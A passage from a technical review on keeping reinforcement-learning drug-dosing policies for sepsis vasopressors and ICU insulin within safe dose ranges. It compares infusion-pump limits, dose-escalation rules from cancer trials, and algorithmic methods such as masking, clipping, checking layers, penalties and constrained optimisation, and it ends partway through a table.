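A drug label can supply a dose range, but only for the uses that a regulator has approved. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen et al., 2022) describes a neonatal intensive care unit where doctors use most drugs outside their labels, so the unit relies on its own written guidelines. The team set upper limits for its infusion pumps by multiplying the highest usual dose of each drug by 1.1, which leaves room for rounding. For norepinephrine, the highest usual dose was 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), so the limit was 0.55.

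Hospital protocols fit local patients better than labels do, but for the same reason they are less suitable for use elsewhere. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports a maximum of 0.8 µg/kg/min for the same drug at a hospital in Bogotá. The Bogotá patients were adults and the Helsinki patients newborns, so both figures may be correct. A team using either figure in a dosing policy would need to know which patients it was for.

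Past records show which doses the policy has evidence about. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* divides vasopressor doses during surgery into five levels using the distribution of doses in its records, so that every level has enough examples to learn from, but this makes the top level depend on past prescribing habits. Records also include mistakes and very high doses that doctors gave as a last resort. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* sensibly tests whether its policies keep patients in conditions that the records cover and, separately, whether vital signs stay within safe limits.

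The treating clinician knows things about the individual patient that the other sources leave out. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give the example of fluid that a patient loses through the skin and breath, which no electronic record captures. Software without that information might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

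A ward will usually need all four sources because each serves a different purpose. The label and the protocol can set the outer limits, and the records show where the policy would have too little data to choose a dose reliably. The treating clinician can then narrow the range for one patient at any time, but no one should widen it beyond the protocol in the middle of a shift on their judgement alone.

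### Abrupt vasopressor changes in a learned policy

Jia and colleagues tested whether a learned sepsis policy followed the clinical practice of changing vasopressor doses gradually. They trained it by deep Q-learning on intensive-care records from a large US database and tested it on the records of 2,160 other patients. The policy chose one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels. The vasopressor levels represented doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min, and clinicians usually consider doses above 0.5 high.

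The team counted the patients with at least one vasopressor dose change of the largest possible size, a jump between 0 and 0.786 from one step to the next. Clinicians made such a jump in 57 patients, and the learned policy recommended one for 756 patients. No patient received the policy's doses, so the 756 figure reflects recommendations made while clinicians were treating the patients differently.

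The policy's description of the patient did not include the change from the previous vasopressor dose, so the team added it. They also added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = λ · max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is a *soft limit*, meaning that the policy can exceed it but incurs the penalty when it does. A *hard limit* is one that the software cannot exceed.

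| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest possible jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated long-term value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy made the jump in 77.5% fewer patients than the original, but still in three times as many as the clinicians did. The threshold of 0.75 is also slightly too high to catch a change from 0.04 to 0.786 (a difference of 0.746), so the policy could take a patient from almost no vasopressor to the top level without incurring a penalty or being counted. Jia and colleagues do report that dose changes became smoother overall.

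The modified policy lost about three-quarters of the original's estimated advantage over clinicians. Part of that advantage may not have been real, since the estimates came from a model fitted to historical data. The study also does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from the extra information about the previous dose.

Work since 2020 has found the same problem. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) examined a sepsis policy trained with a different method, DDPG. Changes of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min made up 21% of its recommended vasopressor doses, against 2.45% of physicians' doses. These are shares of doses, so they can't be compared directly with Jia and colleagues' shares of patients. The paper introducing *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simplified sepsis model for comparing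 algorithms, also warns that policies based only on the patient's current state may change vasopressor doses suddenly.

Fang and colleagues object to a fixed cap on doses because patients differ in what they can tolerate. They try to learn the limits from clinicians' behaviour instead. They generate simulated courses of treatment, some of them unsafe, and train a network to give these a higher penalty than the treatment real patients received. The network uses the patient's history as well as the current state as input. They then train a dosing policy to keep its total penalty below a set bound.

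The researchers report that this eliminated both excessive doses and sudden changes. Ruling out all excessive doses may be too strict, because physicians in the records went above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 2.27% of doses, and some of those patients may have needed it. If the researchers used the same threshold to define an excessive dose, a policy that never crosses it has the fault they find in simple cut-offs. Learned limits also make the policy's doses harder to predict than a printed range does, because a nurse can't read a limit off a neural network.

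Other researchers have started from the clinical setting. In *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (2021), several members of the 2020 team first modelled the workflow that the policy would join. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked from four hazards in sepsis treatment.

### Limits in hospital infusion pumps

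Many hospitals already have software that enforces dose limits. A "smart" infusion pump compares the rate a nurse enters with limits stored in a drug library. A hard limit blocks the entry, while a soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override. Some pumps also warn when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. For every 100 infusions that used a drug library, there were about 20 rate-change warnings, 11 soft-limit warnings and 2.5 hard-limit blocks. Staff overrode 97.8% of the rate-change warnings and 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings.

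The data don't show whether the overrides were right, and many warnings probably concerned ordinary adjustments. But judging by these figures, a pump's change limit would work poorly in a dosing policy. Staff would rarely change what they did if the limit only triggered a warning, and a hard limit would block a great many changes they wanted to make.

Hard limits do stop some extreme entries. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, found 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit over three years, at doses up to 29 times the maximum. Of the 20 they checked by hand, 15 were true discrepancies, and the other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing. In Bogotá, the pumps blocked norepinephrine entries from 0.9 to 280 µg/kg/min. The highest is surely a mistake, but a doctor might have intended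 0.9 for a very sick patient.

Pumps are much worse at catching a dose that is wrong for the patient but normal for the drug. Kuitunen and colleagues entered deliberate errors for two imaginary babies before the limits went into use. The pump gave a warning for all 32 tenfold overdoses but for only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold ones. It also caught just 24 of 98 simulated errors in which a nurse mixed up the rates of two drugs. The pump misses such errors because the same limit applies to every patient, which gives the least protection to those who need the least drug. For dopamine, the lowest usual dose was 2 µg/kg/min and the limit was 16.5, so a baby who needed 2 could receive five times as much without a warning.

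An older survey of infusion errors supports the same conclusion. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a hospital where researchers found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

The limits can be wrong or out of date. In *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, an expert panel lists inaccurate drug libraries among the remaining problems, and Narváez-Martínez and colleagues mention libraries that hospitals are slow to update. Staff can also bypass the library, as they did for 34% of infusions in Bogotá and about 13% in Melton and colleagues' unit, where the library didn't include many of the fluids that nurses were using.

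A dosing policy needs tighter limits than an infusion pump. A pump's limit is meant to catch mistakes, and most infusions never come near it. A policy that explores will deliberately try doses across its whole range. The rule of 1.1 times the highest usual dose may be reasonable for a pump, but it would be unsafe for exploration. Every dose the policy can choose must be one that clinicians would willingly give to the patient being treated.

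### The rule against skipping dose levels

First-in-human cancer trials look for the highest dose with an acceptable risk of severe side effects. Researchers treat small groups of patients one after another, and in many trials they use a statistical model to recommend the next group's dose. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, recommend that such trials never skip an untested level when raising the dose. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025), which traces the rule to 1995, limits each increase to one level, even if the recommended dose is higher.

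Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial that shows why the rule exists. The planned doses were 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg/m² per day, and the investigators were looking for the dose at which about 33% of patients would have severe toxicity. Three patients received 0.5 mg/m², and none had severe toxicity. The model then recommended 6 mg/m² for the next three, twelve times the highest dose given so far. The investigators rejected this and chose 3 mg/m². The trial ended with 5 mg/m² as the selected dose and an estimated 53% risk of severe toxicity at 6 mg/m².

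The investigators broke the rule themselves, though, by skipping a dose. Following it strictly would have put three more patients on that dose, which had a final estimated risk of 12%, far below the target. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* discusses this drawback and suggests that trials consider skipping doses that their data have already shown to be uninteresting.

The rule also has to suit the list of doses. *Backfilling Cohorts in Phase I Dose-Escalation Studies* (2022) uses a different version that caps the next dose at twice the highest dose tried so far. In the leukaemia trial, that version would have allowed a step from 0.5 to 1 and then blocked every further increase, because the next level, 3, is three times 1. *Joint TITE-CRM for Dual Agent Dose Finding Studies* (2025) lets either drug in a two-drug combination go up one level, but not both at once. A sepsis policy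 that sets fluids and vasopressors together could use the same restriction.

These trials limit how far the dose rises from one group of patients to the next, which is separate from limiting how fast it rises within one patient. *Extending the Continual Reassessment Method to accommodate step‐up dosing* (Braun and Mercier, 2022) models the case where each patient starts on lower doses. An insulin policy may need both limits. The first would stop it from trying 6 units on any patient in this state until enough similar patients had received 4 without trouble. The second would stop it from raising one patient's infusion from 2 to 6 in an hour.

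### When the range is too wide or too narrow

The Helsinki limits include a range that is too wide for some patients. The usual maximum for fentanyl, an opioid, was 1 µg/kg per hour for babies born before 37 weeks and 2 for the others, but the pump had a single limit of 2.2. A premature baby could therefore get twice the usual maximum without a warning. The insulin range could also be too wide for some patients. Kidneys help clear insulin from the blood, so 4 units at a glucose of 190 might be too much for a patient with failing kidneys, but a range based on glucose alone would still allow it.

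The harm from a narrow range is harder to see. Suppose another patient is taking high-dose steroids, which raise glucose, and needs 8 units per hour. The state limit stops the policy at 6, and the cumulative limit holds the average to 5. The patient's glucose stays around 210 for hours. The policy learns that 6 units works poorly in patients like this, but it gets no data on 8, so a later reviewer can't tell from the log whether 8 would have helped.

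A patient who needs unusual doses may trigger a cluster of alerts. In one month of Melton and colleagues' study, a single baby accounted for 75% of all alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. The baby probably needed unusual doses, rather than nurses having made the same mistake hundreds of times. Kuitunen and colleagues set no hard limits because an exceptional patient might need more than the usual maximum.

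### Review, expiry and referral

Before anyone uses the policy, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse from the ward should check, state by state, whether they would willingly give each dose the range allows. They can then run test cases, as Kuitunen and colleagues did, and check that the range allows usual doses and rejects known errors. In the insulin example, the cases should include a patient with failing kidneys, a patient on steroids and a glucose reading entered in the wrong units.

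The review has to continue once the policy is in use. Habli and colleagues argue that no one can fully settle the safety of such a system before deployment. In Melton and colleagues' unit, a team from several professions reviewed the pump limits every month and changed the library four or five times a year. Cancer trials sometimes tighten their limits partway through, as in *Phase 1 study of GSK3368715, a type I PRMT inhibitor*. That trial gave doses of 50, 100 and 200 mg, and a protocol amendment limited increases to 50 mg at a time. Trials also have rules for removing a dose. In *Backfilling Cohorts*, if three of three patients, four of six or five of nine have severe toxicity at a dose, that dose and every higher one are ruled out for the rest of the study. A ward could set a similar rule for low glucose at doses inside the range.

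A range should also expire. When glucose moves from 190 to 230 mg/dL, the software can look up the range for the new state, but it may have no record that a tube feed has stopped, that a doctor has started steroids or that the patient is about to go to surgery. The range should lapse when any of these happens, or after a fixed time, perhaps four hours. Until a clinician confirms a new range, the software should propose no doses and the nurse should follow the ward's ordinary insulin protocol.

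The ward needs a rule for flagging patients who seem to need a dose outside the range, so that it doesn't rely on someone noticing. The rule could flag any patient whose glucose is still above target after three hours in a row at the top of the range. Staff should first look for a simpler cause, such as a blocked line or a faulty meter. If they find none, a senior doctor can prescribe the higher dose directly, or set a temporary range for that patient with a written reason and an end time. The range for everyone else stays the same until the next review, when the team can check whether other patients have had the same problem that month.

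## Enforcing the dose range in the algorithm

Developers can keep every proposed dose inside the range by masking, clipping, rescaling or adding a separate check. Penalties and bounds on expected harm only make proposals outside the range less common. The method also affects how the policy explores inside the range, so a nurse may find one system much easier to predict than another with the same limits. All numbers for the insulin patient are illustrative.

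### Removing forbidden doses before the choice

*Masking* takes the forbidden doses off the list before the policy chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express it as a change to the policy's probabilities:

P′(a) = m(a) · P(a) / Σ P(b), summed over all permitted doses b

Here P(a) is the probability that the policy would assign to dose a without a mask, and m(a) is 1 for a permitted dose and 0 for any other. Forbidden doses have a probability of exactly zero, and the division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

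If the policy uses epsilon-greedy exploration, the developer can limit the random draws to the permitted doses by removing all others from the list. With ε at 0.1 and only 2, 3 and 4 units per hour left, the software proposes the greedy dose, 3, with probability 0.933 and each of the other two with probability 0.033. The share of proposals outside the range falls from 6.25% to zero, and the largest possible departure from the greedy dose falls from 7 units per hour to 1.

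Masking makes the surprises much smaller, but the nurse will still see exploratory doses almost as often as before. Over 24 hourly decisions in the same state, the chance of at least one exploratory dose is 1 − 0.933²⁴, or about 81%, compared with about 89% without the range.

If the developer instead applies the formula to the original probabilities for all eight levels, the software proposes 3 units 97.3% of the time and 2 and 4 units 1.3% of the time each. The chance of at least one exploratory dose in 24 decisions falls to 48%. Developers could reasonably call either version masking, and both permit the same three doses, but the first explores two and a half times as often. A hospital should ask which version it is getting. With softmax exploration, the two versions are identical. The softmax policy from the earlier example would propose 3 units about 46% of the time, 4 units 37% and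 2 units 17%, which is nearly what it did without a mask.

Anyone who later evaluates the policy needs the probabilities after masking. In the first version, the software proposes 4 units once in 30 decisions, so an analyst should weight those outcomes by 30. Using the unmasked probability of 0.0125 would give an incorrect weight of 80.

If conflicting limits rule out all eight levels, the masking formula divides by zero, so masking also needs a rule for this case. Krasowski and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that at least one safe choice always exists. On a ward, when no level is allowed, the software should make no proposal and hand the decision to a clinician.

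### Clipping and rescaling a continuous dose

*Clipping* moves any dose outside the range to the nearest limit:

dose = min(max(a, 2), 4)

Suppose the policy chooses doses on a continuous scale, with a best guess of 3.8 units per hour and a standard deviation of 1. About 42% of its draws are above 4, and the software changes them all to 4. Another 4% are below 2 and become 2. The nurse sees 4 far more often than any other number and may mistake the ward's upper limit for the policy's estimate.

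If the best guess were 6, the software would propose exactly 4 about 98% of the time. The nurse can't tell from a single proposal of 4 whether the policy's best guess is 3.8, which is inside the range, or 6, which is well above it. A best guess of 6 would mean either the range is too narrow for this patient or the policy is wrong. The software can keep this information by recording the dose before applying the limits.

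Clipping also affects what the policy learns. Krasowski and colleagues point out that it makes a program explore the limits disproportionately often. In the insulin example, nearly half the data would come from the highest permitted dose, which is the one most likely to cause low glucose. Clipping also lowers the average dose from 3.8 to about 3.5, because it cuts off much more of the upper tail than the lower one.

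*Rescaling* squeezes the policy's whole output scale into the range. If the full scale runs from L to U and the range from l to u, then:

dose = l + (a − L) · (u − l) / (U − L)

With a scale of 0 to 10 and a range of 2 to 4, this becomes 2 + 0.2a. Doses no longer cluster at the limits, but the outputs now correspond to different doses. An output of 3 gives 2.6 units, and an output of 5 gives 3. Krasowski and colleagues, who propose this formula, require the full scale and the range to have the same centre, but here the centres are 5 and 3.

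A policy trained with the rescaling in place can adapt to it by learning which dose each output produces. A policy trained without it would propose doses that are inside the range but wrong. The dose for a given output also depends on the range. If clinicians widen the range to 2 to 6 units, an output of 5 produces a dose of 4 units instead of 3, even though nothing about the patient has changed. The policy therefore needs the current limits as inputs.

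### A separate check on each proposal

A *checking layer* is a program that inspects the policy's proposal before anyone sees it and replaces the dose if it breaks a rule:

final dose = a, if a is permitted in state s

final dose = ψ(s), otherwise

The replacement ψ(s) can be a random permitted dose or a fixed fallback, such as the dose in the ward's ordinary protocol. This choice heavily affects predictability. The table compares the methods for the epsilon-greedy insulin policy with ε at 0.1.

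| Method | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | At least one non-greedy dose in 24 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No range (6.25% of proposals fall outside 2 to 4) | 1.25% | 91.25% | 1.25% | 89% |
| Masking, random draws from the permitted doses | 3.3% | 93.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Masking, formula applied to the original probabilities | 1.3% | 97.3% | 1.3% | 48% |
| Clipping to the nearest limit | 3.75% | 91.25% | 5% | 89% |
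| Checking layer, fallback of 3 units | 1.25% | 97.5% | 1.25% | 46% |
| Checking layer, fallback of 2 units | 7.5% | 91.25% | 1.25% | 89% |

Replacing forbidden doses with the lowest permitted dose, 2 units, makes that dose six times as common as it was without a range, though the choice may seem cautious. Five in six proposals of 2 units would then be replacements for a forbidden dose. A clinician who didn't know this might look for a reason for the dose in the patient's condition and find none.

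The main advantage of a checking layer is that it can be independent of the policy. A pharmacist can read a short table of limits without understanding the neural network, and the check still works if a software update breaks the mask. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use both kinds of protection. Batch-constrained Q-learning filters out rarely used treatments within the policy, and a separate rule-based gate checks vital signs, dose limits and contraindications. If any check fails, the gate switches to a conservative treatment. If blood oxygen is critically low, the system also sends a query to an expert.

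Qin and colleagues tested this only on synthetic patients with five possible treatments. Their "safety rate" is the share of recommendations that pass the gate without being replaced or needing an expert to intervene. It measures how well the policy follows the rules without help, but it doesn't measure patient outcomes.

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection (the general form of clipping) and masking on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and performance improved further when the program lost some reward each time the check intervened. Neither problem resembles treating a patient, so the ranking may not apply to dosing.

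The guarantee in those experiments was also stronger than any a ward could have, because it depended on a model of everything the pendulum or drone might do next. No one has such a model of a hospital patient. Masking, clipping, rescaling and checking can guarantee that each proposed dose is between 2 and 4 units, provided that the software has the right range for the right patient, but 3 units could still cause low glucose in someone who has just stopped eating.

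### Penalties in the reward

A penalty leaves every dose available but makes some of them less rewarding:

r′ = r − λ · c(s, a)

The cost c measures how badly dose a breaks the rules in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the estimated value of 6 units is 0.5 higher than that of 4 units, a penalty of 0.3 won't stop the policy from choosing 6. The penalty has to be larger than any estimated advantage of a forbidden dose. The developer doesn't know that advantage beforehand, and it may come from an error in the value estimates.

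The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose the estimated value rises by 0.2 for each unit above 4, and the penalty is λ times the square of the excess. The policy then does best by choosing:

dose = 4 + 0.1/λ

The dose is 5 units with λ at 0.1, 4.1 with λ at 1, and 4.01 with λ at 10. It approaches the limit of 4 but never reaches it. A penalty proportional to the excess would hold the dose at exactly 4 once λ was above 0.2. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained learning, explains that smooth penalties generally match a hard limit only as the weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite weight under extra conditions. Very large weights also make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

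Penalties also become less practical as the number of forbidden choices grows. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared penalties with masking in a game. Masking continued to work well with more forbidden moves, but programs penalized for each one sometimes struggled to earn even their first reward.

### The AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty

In 2022, Festor and colleagues tested a penalty on the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that some of them had published in 2018. The policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses, and its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

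The team used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. They then counted how often clinicians' decisions met these definitions in 984,269 decision points from intensive-care records. Pressures in the table are in mm Hg, and "blood pressure" is the mean arterial pressure.

| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
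|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose, above 240 mL per hour | Blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

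The four counts add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the total of 21,489 that Festor and colleagues give. Some decisions may have met two definitions, or one of the figures may contain a wrong digit.

The original AI Clinician already made somewhat fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians. The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each recorded decision that met one of the definitions of unsafe, and trained a new policy. They found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change the policy's behaviour.

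| | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Policy trained with the penalty | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the new policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but it made only 6% fewer than the original policy. Nearly 19,000 unsafe recommendations remained, and a mask based on the same four definitions would have removed all of them.

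Removing all of these decisions might have been wrong. Festor and colleagues note that clinicians probably made some of them deliberately. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, and doctors may choose not to treat low blood pressure in someone who is dying. A mask would need exceptions for such patients, with a doctor responsible for each one. The penalty allows for these cases, but it also allows the same dangerous choices for every other patient.

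The team also estimated the value of each policy from the historical records. The median was 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the new one, but these figures are not directly comparable because they use different rewards. The first counts only survival, while the second also includes the 30-point deductions. If the new policy made one penalised decision for every three patients, its score would fall by about 10 points even if just as many patients survived. The 9.5-point difference could therefore come entirely from penalties, or survival could also have changed.

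Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the harsher reward was bound to lower the score, but they still conclude that a trade-off between performance and safety "is not really apparent here". The two scores can't support that conclusion because they were calculated with different rewards. A fair comparison would score both policies on survival alone and report the unsafe decisions separately. The clinicians' score of 0 also comes from the reward without penalties, so it is comparable with the 99.5 but not with the 90.

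### A bound on expected harm

Constrained optimisation saves the developer from having to guess the size of the penalty. The policy has to earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays below a bound d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, a) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(s, a) ] ≤ d

A common version adjusts λ automatically during training, raising it while the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below d. Clinicians can then set d in terms they understand, such as an acceptable number of hours of low glucose, and let the algorithm find λ.

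The bound still applies only to an average. Suppose it limits time below 70 mg/dL to an average of d = 1 hour per patient per day. Ignoring the discount factor, a policy meets this bound if nine patients have no low glucose and the tenth has ten hours of it. It can also meet the bound while proposing 10 units to the patient at 190 mg/dL, if it does so rarely enough.

The average also depends on which patients the policy was trained on. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight constrained methods for recommending insulin injections and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy was trained on a single virtual patient for a given age group and type of treatment, then tested on nine others.

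Seven of the eight methods kept the training patients' glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83% to 89% of the time, while the eighth did badly on both training and new patients. With the seven methods, the new patients' time in this range was only 74% to 78%, below the team's requirement of 80%. Their glucose risk index was between 5.7 and 6.6, compared with under 5, the team's limit, for the training patients.

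Training on one patient makes this a harsh test, and a policy trained on more varied patients would probably lose less. The study still shows why a hospital shouldn't assume that a bound learned in training will hold for its own patients. A mask at 4 units would cap the dose for all of them, whatever their insulin sensitivity, although 4 units might be too much for some.

### Limits that the policy never met in training

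Training a policy without limits and adding a mask when it goes live would keep every proposal within the range, but the policy's value estimates would still include the option of larger doses later. For example, the policy might value 2 units now at 1.05 and 3 units at 1.00, because 8 units an hour later could correct any rise in glucose. With a maximum of 4 units, the true value of starting with 2 might be only 0.85. The policy would still choose 2, and if glucose rose, the mask would block the 8-unit correction and the patient's glucose would stay high.

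In Q-learning, developers can prevent this by applying the same limits when the program looks for the best value in the next state, as batch-constrained Q-learning does with its own filter.

The dose range should also vary during training. If a doctor may narrow a patient's range to 2–3 units at any time, the policy should be trained on both narrow and wide ranges, and it should receive the current limits as inputs.

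A neural network can have a further problem because it uses the same internal features for many states. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes how training without a mask can make permitted choices extremely unlikely in states the program hasn't visited. In the insulin example, the policy might learn from hundreds of ordinary patients that 8 units is a bad choice, and the same training could lower the probability of 8 units for a patient on high-dose steroids, who needs it. A mask added later can't fix this, since it only removes doses. If the range for that patient is 6 to 10 units, the mask will scale up three tiny probabilities that training never corrected for patients like this one.

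The reverse change, removing a mask after training, may do less damage. In the 2020 game experiments, programs that had learned with a mask still behaved usefully after the researchers removed it. This is reassuring about what the programs had learned, but it doesn't justify removing a mask on a ward, where the policy could then propose 10 units, a dose it has no experience with.

If the policy keeps learning while a check or clipping changes some of its doses, developers must also decide which dose it should learn from. Suppose the policy proposes 8 units, the check replaces it with 4, and the patient does well. If the program stores the outcome under 8 units, its estimate for 8 will rise even though the patient received 4. The error may go unnoticed until someone widens the allowed range. Storing the outcome under 4 units is accurate, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest that it suits methods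 such as Q-learning, which can learn from other decision-makers' choices. Methods that learn only from their own latest choices may do better with the original proposal, because the policy did not choose the replacement dose. For these methods, a penalty whenever the check changes a dose can at least make the program less likely to propose 8 again.

Kwon and colleagues also show that hard rules can do harm when developers add them only after training. They added fixed rules, similar to the safety features of commercial insulin pumps, to their trained policies. The rules blocked insulin and required carbohydrate when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. They also blocked insulin when glucose was under 100 and falling. They required a correction dose when glucose was above 250, unless the patient still had at least 2 units of active insulin.

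These rules often made glucose control worse than having no rules. The required correction could overshoot and cause low glucose, which triggered a required meal, which raised glucose again. Kwon and colleagues did not train policies with the rules in place, so the experiment can't separate the harm caused by the rules themselves from the harm caused by adding them after training. But the cycle began with a rule that required insulin. The ward's range of 2 to 4 units also requires insulin, because its lower limit prevents the policy from proposing 0 or 1. Clinicians should be at least as careful with that limit as with the upper one.

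### Hard and soft limits in simulated dosing

Kwon and colleagues got better results from a soft filter. A separate model predicts how glucose will change after each of the policy's leading candidate doses. If predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the filter subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from that dose's log-probability, then rescales the probabilities. For the better policies, this raised the time in the target range by up to 14 percentage points.

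Subtracting 5 multiplies a dose's weight by about 0.007. If the policy is evenly split between a dangerous dose and a safe one, the chance of the dangerous dose drops from 50% to 0.7%. But if the policy gives the dangerous dose a 99% probability, the chance after filtering is still about 40%. This is probably part of why the fixed rules could do better than the filter when the policy was poor.

The filter comes with a mathematical guarantee about glucose, which a dose range lacks. If the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with a probability of at most α, a dose whose predicted minimum is at least 80 mg/dL will keep the patient at or above 70 with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee covers only doses that pass this check, and because the penalty is finite, the filter sometimes allows a dose that fails. The check also switches off when glucose is between 60 and 80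 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it overreact. The soft filter used forecasts while the hard rules used only current readings, so the better results may have come from the forecasts and not from the soft penalty.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to directly comparing a hard cap with a penalty. Its policy for simulated type 1 diabetes decides every five minutes whether to give fast-acting or longer-lasting insulin, and can give insulin at most 40 times a day. The software masks every option that would exceed this cap. With a penalty instead of the cap, the policy gave insulin 82.6 times a day, more than twice as often. Time in the target glucose range was 5.6 percentage points lower with the hard cap than with the penalty.

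| | Hard cap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Times the policy gave insulin per day | 40 | 82.6 |
| Time in target range | 5.6 points lower | 5.6 points higher |

This picture of the trade-off seems plausible, but it comes from one training run on one virtual adolescent with one pattern of meals. The cap also limits how often the policy acts, not how much insulin it gives. In one simulated day, the policy used the last of its 40 decisions after 18.8 hours and could give no more insulin for the remaining five hours. Glucose stayed in range that day, but it might not have after a large late meal, which the test didn't include.

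Mguni and colleagues also tried two constrained methods that penalized giving insulin, and both gave too little. Patients spent only 11% to 12% of the time in range, and glucose settled between 255 and 375 mg/dL. Time below range was zero, so these policies would have looked perfectly safe if judged only on low glucose. The researchers rightly don't blame the constraints alone, because an ordinary version of the same kind of learner, without the penalty, did almost as badly after the same short training.

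Evidence from outside medicine shows more clearly how unreliable penalties can be. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a hard override on three simulated control tasks, and it allowed no violations, by construction. When a self-adjusting penalty replaced it, the best saved version of the policy broke the limit up to 35% of the time on a simulated drone, and the final version did so 59% of the time. On a pendulum task, the final versions broke the limit 43% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Some training runs must therefore have kept to the limit far better than others, so a developer who trained only once could easily have concluded that the penalty worked.

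*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends using soft penalties during training and a hard filter once the policy is in use. Soft limits suit exploration in a simulator and rules that express preferences, while hard limits suit cases where a single violation could be catastrophic. The combination makes sense for dosing if the penalties and the filter use the same range. Otherwise, the policy will first encounter the filter's limits when it is dosing a patient.

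For a policy with a short list of doses, such as the insulin example, masking in both training and use is simpler. The ward can then add a separate check, with its own copy of the limits, that replaces any dose outside them. If the check ever replaces a dose, either the mask has failed or the two copies of the limits no longer match, and the ward should stop using the policy until someone finds out which.

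## Testing the policy before it is used on patients

A team has to test whether the policy is consistent and whether its doses would help, because a policy can stay inside its dose range and still dose badly. For the insulin patient, again with illustrative numbers, a policy that always proposed 2 units per hour would never break a limit, but the patient's glucose might stay above target all day. A policy that drew at random from 2, 3 and 4 units per hour would also stay within the limits, but no nurse could predict its next proposal.

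### Mapping the proposed doses

The easiest test is to run the policy on a grid of invented patient states and list the dose it proposes for each. For insulin, the grid might combine 25 glucose levels from 60 to 300 mg/dL, five rates of change and the eight possible current infusion rates, which makes 1,000 states. Exploration should be off so that the list contains only greedy doses. The team repeats the test for several policies trained on the same data with different random seeds, because policies that perform alike can recommend different doses, as Lu and colleagues found with vasopressors.

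The table shows a small part of such a map. Glucose is rising slowly and the last dose was 3 units per hour, so the range is 2 to 4. In this version, the software clips each policy's dose to the nearest limit if it falls outside that range.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Doses before the limits, five training runs | Doses after the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 190 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
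| 200 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 |
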